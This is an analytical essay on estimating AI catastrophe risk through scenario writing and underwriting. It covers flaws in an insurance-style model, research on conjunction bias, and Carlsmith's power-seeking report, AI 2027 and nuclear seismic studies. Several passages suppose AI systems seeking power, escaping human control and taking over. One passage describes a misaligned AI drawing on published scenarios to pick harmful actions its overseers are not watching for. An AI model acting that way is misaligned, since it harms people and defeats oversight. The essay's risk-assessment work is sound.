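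This assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. The next table shows how the $4 billion example changes if they get both frequencies wrong by the same factor. As in the paper, the other analyst sees a fifth of whatever the underwriters estimate.

| Underwriters' frequencies | Total from the process | Total from the other analyst | Error of the process | Error of the other analyst |
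|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Correct | $4 billion | $0.8 billion | none | $3.2 billion |
| 1.67 times too high | $6.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 5 times too high | $20 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion | none |
| 10 times too high | $40 billion | $8 billion | $36 billion | $4 billion |

If the underwriters estimate the frequencies too low, the process still does better than the other analyst, but it does worse once they overstate them by more than two-thirds. That is a small margin, because experts' probabilities for such events often differ by a factor of ten or more. If the frequencies are five times too high, the other analyst gets exactly the right answer, because overlooking four-fifths of the risks happens to cancel the exaggeration.

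Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors, but only in the estimated losses, and they assume that these errors average zero. Such errors increase the variance of the loss but leave the expected loss correct. For scenario B, errors with a standard deviation of $1 trillion would raise the standard deviation of the yearly loss from $71 billion to $77 billion, a small increase compared with the benefit of learning about a $2 trillion risk.

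Errors in estimates of rare events probably don't average out to zero. If an underwriter is equally likely to estimate the expected loss ten times too high or ten times too low, the estimates will average about five times the correct figure, because the average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05. Underwriters can also err in the same direction because they all read the same text or use the same software, and recruiting more of them wouldn't fix that.

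### Why the underwriters have to be sceptical

Carpenter and colleagues consider whether both the agency and the underwriters might be too anxious. They call a catastrophe a "red line event" if its expected loss would lead a regulator to ban AI or delay its adoption. Suppose the regulator's limit is $10 billion and the true total is $4 billion. A tenfold overestimate of $40 billion would trigger a ban, while the analyst who doesn't speculate would report $8 billion, which is under the limit. Carpenter and colleagues accept that such false alarms can happen and say they are more likely in the early rounds. That is true if the agency averages its estimates, because later rounds dilute a bad one. If it adds them up, the $36 billion error stays in the total.

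In the case they find more promising, the scenario authors are anxious but the underwriters are "chill", and assign lower frequencies to more extreme stories. This offsets an exaggerated loss only if the frequency falls at least in proportion. Suppose an author inflates the loss in scenario B from $2 trillion to $20 trillion, and the underwriters accept the figure. If they leave the frequency at 1 in 1,000, the expected annual loss rises from $2 billion to $20 billion. If they halve the frequency, it still rises to $10 billion. They have to cut the frequency to 1 in 10,000 to bring the expected loss back to $2 billion.

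Carpenter and colleagues give their own condition for the underwriters' scepticism to improve the estimate. As printed, it can't hold, because it requires a quantity defined as negative to be greater than a positive one. They presumably meant to compare the sizes of the two. More importantly, they don't model how underwriters adjust their estimates, saying only that this would probably depend on the underwriters' experience, expertise and capacity. The conclusion that underwriters would restrain anxious authors therefore rests on the assumption that underwriters are sceptical.

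The argument for separating the roles has a similar gap. Carpenter and colleagues say that separation lets underwriters approach a narrative sceptically and give it a low frequency. They describe the two jobs as "plausibly independent" in the terrorism data call and presume them independent in their own analysis. But the data call can't show underwriters giving an implausible story a low frequency, because it doesn't collect frequency estimates.

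Since the underwriters have to read the text, their estimates can be independent of it only in the sense that an author's exaggeration doesn't increase the underwriters' errors. That is doubtful if a vivid story makes an event seem more likely.

The model compares speculating with not speculating, and it includes no case in which one team does both jobs. If a single person wrote the narratives and estimated the numbers equally well, the results on missed losses and missed variance would be the same. Yet the paper's abstract lists the value of keeping the roles independent among the things that analysis of the model reveals.

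Carpenter and colleagues also want the two activities to proceed with "each informing and refining the other over time", but their model excludes such learning. In practice, if an underwriter told the scenario writers that a provider's backups couldn't fail in the way described, the next narrative would improve. The writers might also learn which details persuade the underwriters, which would gradually make the two groups less independent.

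Underwriters have not always been sceptical in the right way. Before the September 11 attacks, as Trout recounts, insurers typically covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra cost, so they treated a real danger as negligible. Trout adds that underwriters now say they are very uncertain about terrorism models but consider them better than nothing.

Nuclear insurers did better. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, partly because their engineers inspected power plants. This is a reason to want estimators who know the technology well, which may be hard to arrange for AI if they see only a written narrative.

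### When should the agency stop?

Carpenter and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there is a best point to stop speculating about a given risk, although that point may never come. In practice, the agency should run another round if writing and underwriting the narrative costs no more than the benefit it adds. The benefit has three parts: more accurate estimates, ideas for preventing the catastrophe, and an "option value" that the paper doesn't explain.

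The rule measures the value of accuracy by penalizing errors. Suppose a round costs $5 million and each dollar of overlooked expected loss carries a penalty of 1 cent. The agency expects the next narrative to reveal a risk with an expected annual loss of $2 billion, of which an analyst who doesn't speculate would miss $1.6 billion. The round is worth $16 million and should go ahead. If the agency expects to find a risk of only $200 million, and the analyst would miss the same share, the benefit falls to $1.6 million. The agency should then stop unless it expects at least $3.4 million of further benefit from prevention ideas and option value.

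To use the rule, the agency has to guess the value of a scenario that nobody has thought of yet. People don't think of catastrophes in order of size, so ten minor scenarios in a row are weak evidence that the eleventh won't be scenario B. An agency that stops can at least start again later, though Carpenter and colleagues note that an institute that closed might lose its expertise for good.

A more serious problem is that exaggerated estimates make speculation look more valuable, because the rule uses the underwriters' own figures to calculate the overlooked loss. An agency that followed the rule would be keenest to continue the speculation when its underwriters were exaggerating most. In the example with two risks, accurate figures give an overlooked loss of $3.2 billion and a benefit of $32 million. If the underwriters overstate both frequencies tenfold, the overlooked loss appears to be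 $32 billion and the benefit $320 million.

In another version of the paper's rule, the cost of a narrative is proportional to the logarithm of one plus its number of events, so a narrative with 20 events costs only 70% more than one with five. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the cost could instead rise more steeply with each added event as the events interact. The extra detail makes the loss estimates more precise but doesn't correct a bias.

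### Clusters, blind spots and AI systems that read the scenarios

In the model, catastrophes are independent, but Carpenter and colleagues say that real ones may cluster, for example when attackers discover a new flaw and use it repeatedly. Suppose attacks costing $1 billion each happen once a year on average. If they arrive independently, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is also $1 billion. If instead nine years in ten have no attacks and the tenth has ten on average, the expected loss is the same but the standard deviation is about $3.2 billion.

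One disaster can also cause another, as when a power failure stops trains and closes markets. Carpenter and colleagues think the model could include such links. Awiszus and colleagues are less optimistic about the standard insurance approach. They say insurers need to model the network to account for attacks that spread from firm to firm, such as computer worms.

The agency's choice of scenarios may be biased too. Its writers may choose events that resemble past ones, make good drama or fall within their own field. A team of cybersecurity specialists might write twenty scenarios about cloud outages and none about epidemics. Carpenter and colleagues recommend diverse teams and audits of how they choose scenarios. They also say that biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. This is true if the underwriters estimate the new scenarios well, but a bad estimate can make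 the total less accurate, as the tenfold example shows.

Publishing the narratives could give ideas to criminals or to a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such a system might then choose a harmful action that nobody had imagined and that its overseers weren't looking for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some of the work secret. But outsiders couldn't check a secret scenario, other agencies couldn't build on it, and underwriters would need clearance to price the risk it describes.

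### A government data call for AI

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the US government set up a yearly exercise for AI modelled on the terrorism data call. It points out that organisations such as RAND already run war games about AI, but that these don't produce systematic estimates of the losses. Insurers have the statisticians, actuaries and computing power to produce them, and regularly make such estimates with their own money at stake.

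They also argue that only a government can make enough insurers take part. They estimate that more than 700 insurers took part in the 2017 terrorism data call, compared with the 57 firms Lloyd's relied on for its scenario exercises in 2023. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because small insurers answer the data call but not its scenario question.

Carpenter and colleagues consider the objection that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, on a scale far beyond one attack in Virginia. They reply that a bioweapon or a cyberattack would cause damage similar to what insurers already study, whether or not AI was involved. They add that people considered terrorism insurance a lost cause in the autumn of 2001, and that nobody can know whether a data call for AI is workable without trying it. Insurers have already modelled an attack on nuclear power plants with losses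 of more than $240 billion. These arguments make a good case for a trial, at least for disasters whose damage has precedents. The case is weaker for something like an AI system escaping human control, because insurers have no comparable event to start from.

The essay's claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears has less support. Carpenter and colleagues say that the terrorism data call gives less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. But the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack happens, so an insurer that considers the scenario absurd still has to report its full loss. An AI version could give less weight to implausible catastrophes only if respondents also had to estimate how frequent each scenario is, and were good at it.

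The government would also have to ask for estimates of the whole economic loss, which insurers know less about than their own contracts. Terrorism insurers can look up what their own policies would pay, because the law requires them to offer the cover. No such law exists for AI, and an insurer that had excluded AI from its policies could truthfully answer zero, even for a scenario that cost the country $2 trillion.

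Carpenter and colleagues describe the existing programme as "remarkably cheap", with outlays of $4 million to $7 million a year. That figure covers government spending but not the insurers' work. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Seeks Insurer Data on Terrorism Risk Program* gives an official estimate that 1,015 respondents spend a total of 51,070 hours a year, or about 50 hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time adds about $5.1 million a year.

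Even the combined figure is tiny compared with the losses at issue, but it pays for only one new scenario a year. After 20 years an agency would have 20 scenarios, and the early ones would describe AI systems that nobody used any more. A programme that estimated losses and frequencies for dozens of scenarios a year would cost considerably more.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the more modest proposal that the Federal Insurance Office choose an attack involving AI as the scenario for one of its existing data calls. The report says this would draw insurers' attention to the risk, and that such light interventions have worked well before. Elsewhere it says AI scenarios should come with numbers, including the largest probable loss and the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years. The existing data call couldn't supply the once-in-100-years figures, because they depend on how often losses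 of that size occur.

The U.S. Treasury could do this without a new programme, but it says the current one runs only until 31 December 2027, so it would have to act soon or rely on an extension. The exercise would still cover only terrorism, so an accident at an AI company, or harm caused by a system without any attacker, would need a separate data call.

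## Does writing or reading a scenario distort its probability?

Carpenter and colleagues propose an exercise in which underwriters read a detailed story and then judge how likely it is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have often found that a plausible story raises people's probability estimates. They have also found that people who think of an answer themselves are sometimes less sure of it than people who only read it, which complicates the case for handing scenarios to outsiders.

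### A plausible cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe a test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

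The table adds two similar questions. Students answered the one about the flood.

| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 | 3.1% |

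The conjunction fallacy is rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. If describing how the attackers got in raised estimates by the same factor as mentioning the invasion of Poland did, an underwriter's estimate for scenario B would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 300, and the expected annual loss would rise from $2 billion to $6.7 billion.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a story supplies a cause, people naturally think about how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the whole story. In one test, they asked students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought it more likely that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question instead paired Mr F.'s heart attack with a different man, Mr G., being over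 55, only 29% made this mistake, because one man's age doesn't help to explain another man's heart attack.

Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a Mr P., and 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement said he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% thought so.

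In another experiment, playing for money made little difference. Students could bet on one of several sequences of dice rolls. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra roll added, so it was certain to be less likely, but it looked more typical of the dice. Of the students playing for $25, 65% chose it, compared with 62% of those playing for nothing. Underwriters have more practice than students and more to lose, but a financial stake alone may not protect them from this error.

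None of the forecasters in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked, in which case the others' estimate of 0.14% was the worse one. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't work for the question about Mr F., because each student saw both statements. It matters for AI because the purpose of writing scenarios is to point out dangers that estimators would otherwise miss. A higher estimate after reading a scenario could be a correction, an exaggeration or some of each.

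### Treating the story as true

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without reading a story about it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people imagined or explained a possibility, and found that they became more confident that it was true. Koehler argued that people do such tasks by temporarily assuming that the possibility is true and checking how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further information they look for, which makes other possibilities seem less likely. On this account,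 any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it.

Estimating a loss is such a task, because the underwriter has to work through the damage as if the attack had happened. If Koehler is right, an underwriter in an AI exercise who estimated the loss first would then give a higher frequency than if they had estimated the frequency first. The organiser could ask for the frequency first, or ask different people for each estimate.

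### Longer lists, larger totals

Specific examples come to mind more easily than the general category they belong to. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but the median answer was 13.4 in the first group and 4.7 in the second.

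Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a theory of such judgements, called support theory. People judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strongly the available evidence seems to favour it:

judged probability = support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternatives)

People usually give more support to a description that lists an event's parts than to one that leaves them implicit. Suppose an underwriter gives "an AI-aided attack that costs $2 trillion" a support of 1 and "no such attack" a support of 99, so the judged probability of an attack is 1%. The organiser then splits the attack into attacks on power grids, cloud providers, payment systems and hospitals, and the underwriter gives each a support of 0.5. Their total support is 2, so the judged probability rises to 2 ÷ 101,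 or about 2%, and the expected annual loss rises from $20 billion to about $40 billion.

By contrast, people tend to underestimate the probability of whatever a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and others showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed some branches, the missing causes belonged under "all other problems", but people didn't raise their estimate for that branch nearly enough. In later studies, people corrected much of this error when encouraged to think of specific causes in the "other" category.

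An agency that includes an "other" category in its list of AI catastrophes should expect estimators to assign that category too little probability. Splitting it into specific catastrophes helps if estimators have overlooked real dangers, but it can also raise their total estimate simply because the list is longer. One check is to ask some estimators for the total and others for the parts, and publish both results.

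### When authors are less confident than readers

In experiments published in 1994, Koehler found that people who came up with an answer to an open question, such as which film would win the Oscar for Best Picture, were less confident in it than people who judged the same answer without having produced it. On general-knowledge questions, those who produced the answers were also better calibrated and better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their lower confidence is the reverse of what the evidence above suggests, which is that authors should be the most likely to overestimate a scenario's probability because they spend the most time imagining it.

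The likely reason is that people who come up with an answer consider several others first and still have those in mind when they judge it. Someone who only receives the answer compares it with a vague "something else". In terms of support theory, suppose a proposed answer has a support of 3. A reader who gives "something else" a support of 3 will be 50% confident. An author who remembers three specific alternatives, with supports of 2, 2 and 1, will be 38% confident (3 ÷ (3 + 2 + 2 + 1)).

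Two further results fit this explanation. When everyone could see the full list of possible answers, those who chose an answer were more confident in it than those who only evaluated the choice. When Koehler gave the authors an unrelated task between answering and judging, they became about as confident as the readers, presumably because they had forgotten the alternatives.

Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, tested the effect again on three kinds of task. In the first, participants identified 60 countries from their outlines and a few clues, such as population and literacy rate. In the second, they guessed the dates of historical events. In the third, they played a psychiatrist choosing drug doses for simulated patients, and saw the result after each dose.

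| Task | Authors' confidence | Readers' confidence | How often the answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a country | 38% | 50% | 32% |
| Identify a country, judging only after all 60 guesses | 37% | 56% | 29% |
| Date an event, within a set margin | 43% | 47% | 23% |
| Choose an effective dose | 60% | 53% | 27% |

The original result held for countries. For dates, the difference was not statistically significant, and for drug doses it was reversed. A delay made no difference to the scenario authors this time. The delay came between one country and another of the same kind, so they may still have had the earlier alternatives in mind.

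In *Self-selection bias in hypothesis comparison* (Whitman and Woodward, 2012), participants chose among hypotheses they could already see and didn't have to remember anything. In all four experiments, they thought a hypothesis more likely if they had selected it themselves than if a computer had, even though the evidence was equally strong. This matches Koehler's result for fixed lists. Authors seem to have an advantage when they have to think of the alternatives themselves, but they seem to favour their own choice when everyone can see the alternatives.

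Writing an AI scenario is more like the first situation. Before settling on an unknown software flaw for scenario A, the author may have considered a bribed employee, a stolen password and a version in which the provider's staff notice the attack in time. An underwriter who reads only the finished story may think of none of these and overestimate the chance that events will happen as described. In that case, having different people write the scenario and estimate its probability would remove the author's attachment to the scenario but also the author's knowledge of the alternatives.

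The comparison is loose because one answer to each of Koehler's questions had to be right. The main alternative to a catastrophe in any given year is that it doesn't happen, and an underwriter will consider that without being prompted. Missing alternatives matter more for the steps within the scenario, such as what the attackers do once they control the update system.

The drug task is closer to the position of an AI developer judging its own safeguards, because the developer has also chosen a course of action and has to say whether it will work. People in that position were more confident than outsiders, so outside estimators may be more useful for judging whether a safeguard will hold than for judging which of several attacks is most likely. But the outsiders were also too optimistic, giving the doses a 53% chance of success, about twice the actual rate.

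### Can readers recover the alternatives?

Asking readers to think of an alternative before they judged the answer made no significant difference to their confidence when Koehler and Harvey tried it in all three experiments. The readers' alternatives weren't independent of what they had read. When readers supplied their own dates for the historical events, their guesses were on average 82 years from the author's, while the guesses of two authors who hadn't seen each other's were 167 years apart. Readers who treat their own nearby guess as independent support for the author's will become too confident.

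Koehler and Harvey suggest testing whether writing down the alternative before seeing the answer helps. For the cloud attack, the agency could ask underwriters to list the ways a provider might lose a region for a week before sending them the narrative. It could also send the versions the author rejected. These steps may not work. In a 1980 experiment on a related remedy, people became less overconfident after writing down reasons for and against each possible answer, but Sieck (2007) reports that researchers have since had difficulty replicating this.

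### One exact story or a class of events?

Carpenter and colleagues want narratives rich in causal detail, but the conjunction experiments suggest that such detail can make an implausible event seem likelier.

Each uncertain detail makes the exact story less likely. If a story contains ten details, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is 11%. With 20 such details, it is about 1%. Readers don't normally do this multiplication. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier studies in which people generally gave a combination of events a higher probability than their own estimates for the individual events implied.

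An underwriter could do the multiplication correctly and still give a useless answer, as with the bomb on an Atlanta street corner. Each row of these invented figures for scenario A adds a detail to the row above.

| Event | Chance per year | Expected annual loss at $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-aided attack shuts down a large cloud region for about a week | 1 in 100 | $500 million |
| The attackers use the update system (30% of such attacks) | 1 in 333 | $150 million |
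| The victim is one named provider (20% of those) | 1 in 1,667 | $30 million |
| Service returns on exactly the sixth day (15% of those) | about 1 in 11,000 | $4.5 million |

An agency that wants to know the risk from week-long outages needs the first row. Using the last row would understate the loss by a factor of more than 100.

The agency could define the class by the details that greatly change the loss, such as the number of customers affected and the rough length of the outage, and label the other details as examples.

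The loss estimate also has to match the class of events. Scenario authors may choose a dramatic example that costs well above the average for its class. If the outage in a scenario costs $50 billion, but week-long outages cost $20 billion on average and have a frequency of 1% a year, using the scenario's cost gives an expected loss of $500 million a year instead of $200 million.

The order and wording of the questions can reduce the distortion. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one.

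| Form of the question | Students who gave the combination the higher figure |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Number of men out of 100, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that many such biases can be "made to disappear" if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews the long dispute that followed. On these figures, the error becomes much rarer but doesn't disappear.

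For the cloud attack, an organiser could ask the underwriter to picture 1,000 years like this one and estimate in how many a large cloud region would go down for about a week, for any reason. The underwriter would then estimate in how many of those years the cause would be an attack, and in how many of those AI would be decisive. An underwriter who answers in this order can't give the narrow event a higher frequency than the broad one. The method is harder to apply to AI systems escaping human control, because nobody has a clear picture of 1,000 comparable years.

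### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report in 2021 on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. He both wrote the scenario and estimated its probability. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, explains that he divided the route to catastrophe into steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070.

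Carlsmith invited other people to review the report and estimate the same probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to well above 50%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters nearly the same questions.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, developers can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
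| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

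The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the chance of at least $1 trillion of damage, which is 13.5% on Carlsmith's figures and 10.4% on the superforecasters', close enough that an insurer could use either. They disagree mostly about whether such damage would lead to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures imply a 38% chance that it would, and the superforecasters' imply 2%.

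The 10.4% is only a rough guide, because multiplying a group's median answers to separate questions doesn't necessarily give its median overall estimate. Suppose three forecasters give two premises probabilities of 5% and 90%, 90% and 5%, and 5% and 5%. The median for each premise is 5%, so the product of the medians is 0.25%. But multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 4.5%, 4.5% and 0.25%, and the median of these is 4.5%. A similar effect may explain why the superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their answers.

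They also answered a simpler question that didn't involve the six premises. They gave a 40% chance that AI would match human abilities generally by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, AI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these figures imply a 2.4% chance, more than double the 1%. But the 2.4% covers another 130 years, so the difference doesn't prove that the premises lowered the estimate.

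Some reviewers thought that Carlsmith's premises lowered his estimate. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith's framing may systematically push estimates down. Carlsmith asked what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could also ask what has to go right for humanity to become safe. If safety requires a technical solution, competent governments and no reckless developer, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, then the chance of safety is 51% and the chance of something going wrong is 49%. Lifland compared this objection with one from Nate Soares, who thought it might be more natural to see the catastrophe as something that could happen in many ways than as the result of a single chain of events.

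Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps also compounds any caution in the estimates. If an estimator makes each of six probabilities 10% too low, the product is 47% too low. The usual conjunction effect is the opposite error, in which people who judge a whole story at once tend to rate its probability too high. An organiser could ask for the overall estimate first and the steps afterwards, then have the estimators explain any large gap between the overall estimate and the product of the steps.

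Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' answers didn't move him far, because he found few of their arguments persuasive and was unsure how much to trust their record on such long-range questions. Attachment to his own scenario could explain this, but he had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

### AI 2027: authors forecasting their own scenario

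*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI systems might take over the work of AI research and become far more capable than people within about a year. In one ending the AI systems take control from humanity, and in the other people slow AI development and keep control. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it with three others at the AI Futures Project, a research group. They said they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality", in effect offering it as one example of a class of similar scenarios.

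The two endings give readers an alternative to the catastrophe, which may counteract the effect that Koehler found. But both endings follow from the same rapid progress in 2027, so readers who want to judge how likely that progress is would have to imagine slower versions themselves.

Newspapers later confused the date in the *AI 2027* story with the authors' overall forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected that reporters had compared its old modal (most likely) date with newer median dates. It accepted that it hadn't displayed the old medians very prominently. The two dates can be years apart. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, 2029 a 12% chance and 2030 a 10% chance, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. A story set in 2027 has at most a 20% chance of getting the year right.

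One outside critic worked through the code behind the authors' forecast and criticised its assumptions about growth. In one version of the model, AI systems can do tasks of a certain length, and each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the time for infinitely many doublings is:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

Under the model, AI will therefore handle tasks of unlimited length within about four years, whether it starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. So the forecast depends heavily on the growth assumption and very little on what AI can do now. The authors gave this version only part of the weight in their forecast. Lifland later discussed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), when these task lengths become infinite.

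Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared their scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed in the story. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. Its forecasts had already begun to move earlier, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

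In November 2026 the authors revised their forecasts again. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the original scenario. All the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

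Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. If METR's estimate is right, Kokotajlo and his colleagues, whose scenario is famously alarming, had underestimated how fast things would move. The estimate is uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. It also concerns the pace of research, so it is little help in judging which of the two endings is more likely.

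People who hadn't written the scenario reacted similarly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, though many others remain sceptical. A wish to defend their story therefore can't fully explain the authors' revision.

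### Who chooses to write scenarios?

The gap between Carlsmith's 5% and the superforecasters' 1% is not a reliable measure of how writing a scenario changes the writer's estimate. People choose to write about AI catastrophe partly because they already think it likely, so Carlsmith might have said 5% before he started writing. The superforecasters also differed from him in expertise and in how they had earned their reputation. They read a report containing his figures, which may have pulled theirs towards his, and his employer paid for the exercise, so they weren't entirely independent of him.

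With *AI 2027*, it is even harder to separate the effect of writing the scenario from the characteristics of the people who wrote it. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his earlier predictions about AI held up well. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. If their forecasts prove better than those of outsiders, their skill may be the reason. People who expect human-level AI soon also tend to differ in their other forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected it before 2030 tended to predict higher AI benchmark scores for 2025.

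A researcher would have to assign the roles at random to isolate their effect. Sixty forecasters could first estimate the probability of, say, a cloud outage of more than two days in the next six months. Twenty of them would then write a scenario leading to such an outage, twenty would each read one of those scenarios, and twenty would do neither, before all sixty answered again. A larger rise in the writers' estimates than in the readers' would favour using outside estimators. If the readers' estimates rose more, Koehler's result would apply to scenarios too. With enough such questions, the researcher could also check the forecasts against the outcomes to see whether the scenarios had made them more or less accurate.

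## What have nuclear safety, food safety and banking learned about dividing these roles?

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from fields that have divided this kind of work for decades. They divide it differently because each had a different problem to fix.

### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

The owner of a nuclear plant needs to know how often the ground beneath it will shake hard enough to cause damage. Strong earthquakes are rare in the central and eastern United States, so two large studies of the region in the 1980s relied on expert judgement. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran one for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute ran the other. Their average results differed significantly, and so did the judgements of individual experts within each study.

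The NRC, the institute and the US Department of Energy then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how such studies should use experts. The committee gave its advice in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), and reported that when hazard studies reach different results, the cause is commonly the procedure rather than the science.

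Experts in these studies disagree about matters such as how large an earthquake a fault can produce and how quickly shaking weakens with distance. They set out the rival models as branches of a "logic tree" and give each branch a weight. Suppose damaging shaking has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 under one model and 1 in 10,000 under another, and the experts give the models weights of 30% and 70%:

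0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00037, or about 1 in 2,700

Whoever sets the models' weights strongly influences the result. Without assigned roles, that person could be the scientist who invented one of the models.

### Who may argue and who must weigh

The current guidance, the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), gives every participant a defined role. These are the main ones:

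| Role | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data, including its gaps and uncertainties | Doesn't interpret what the data mean for the hazard |
| Proponent | Argues for a model and defends it under questioning | Has no part in weighting the models |
| Evaluator | Examines all the relevant data and models, and challenges the proponents | Must be impartial, even about their own models |
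| Integrator | Selects or builds the models for the final distribution and weights them | Leaves out any model they can't defend |
| Peer reviewer | Follows the study throughout, checking the procedure and the reasons for each decision | Doesn't help to make the estimates |

The same people serve as evaluators and integrators. In a large study they form teams of five or more, which meet the other participants at three workshops. The first covers the data and the issues that affect the hazard most. At the second, proponents debate competing models. At the third, the reviewers question each team about its preliminary model. The reviewers must find the model's justification adequate, even if they disagree with the model.

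Team members who have published their own models can argue for one at a set point in the study, as long as everyone present knows they have changed roles and they return to being impartial afterwards. The team's leader has to remove any member who won't stop favouring one side. The NRC reports that people who argued for their own models were willing to reveal weaknesses in them, and that some proposed leaving their models out. These accounts are anecdotes from people who run such studies, but they suggest that experts can sometimes set aside their attachment to an idea when their role requires it.

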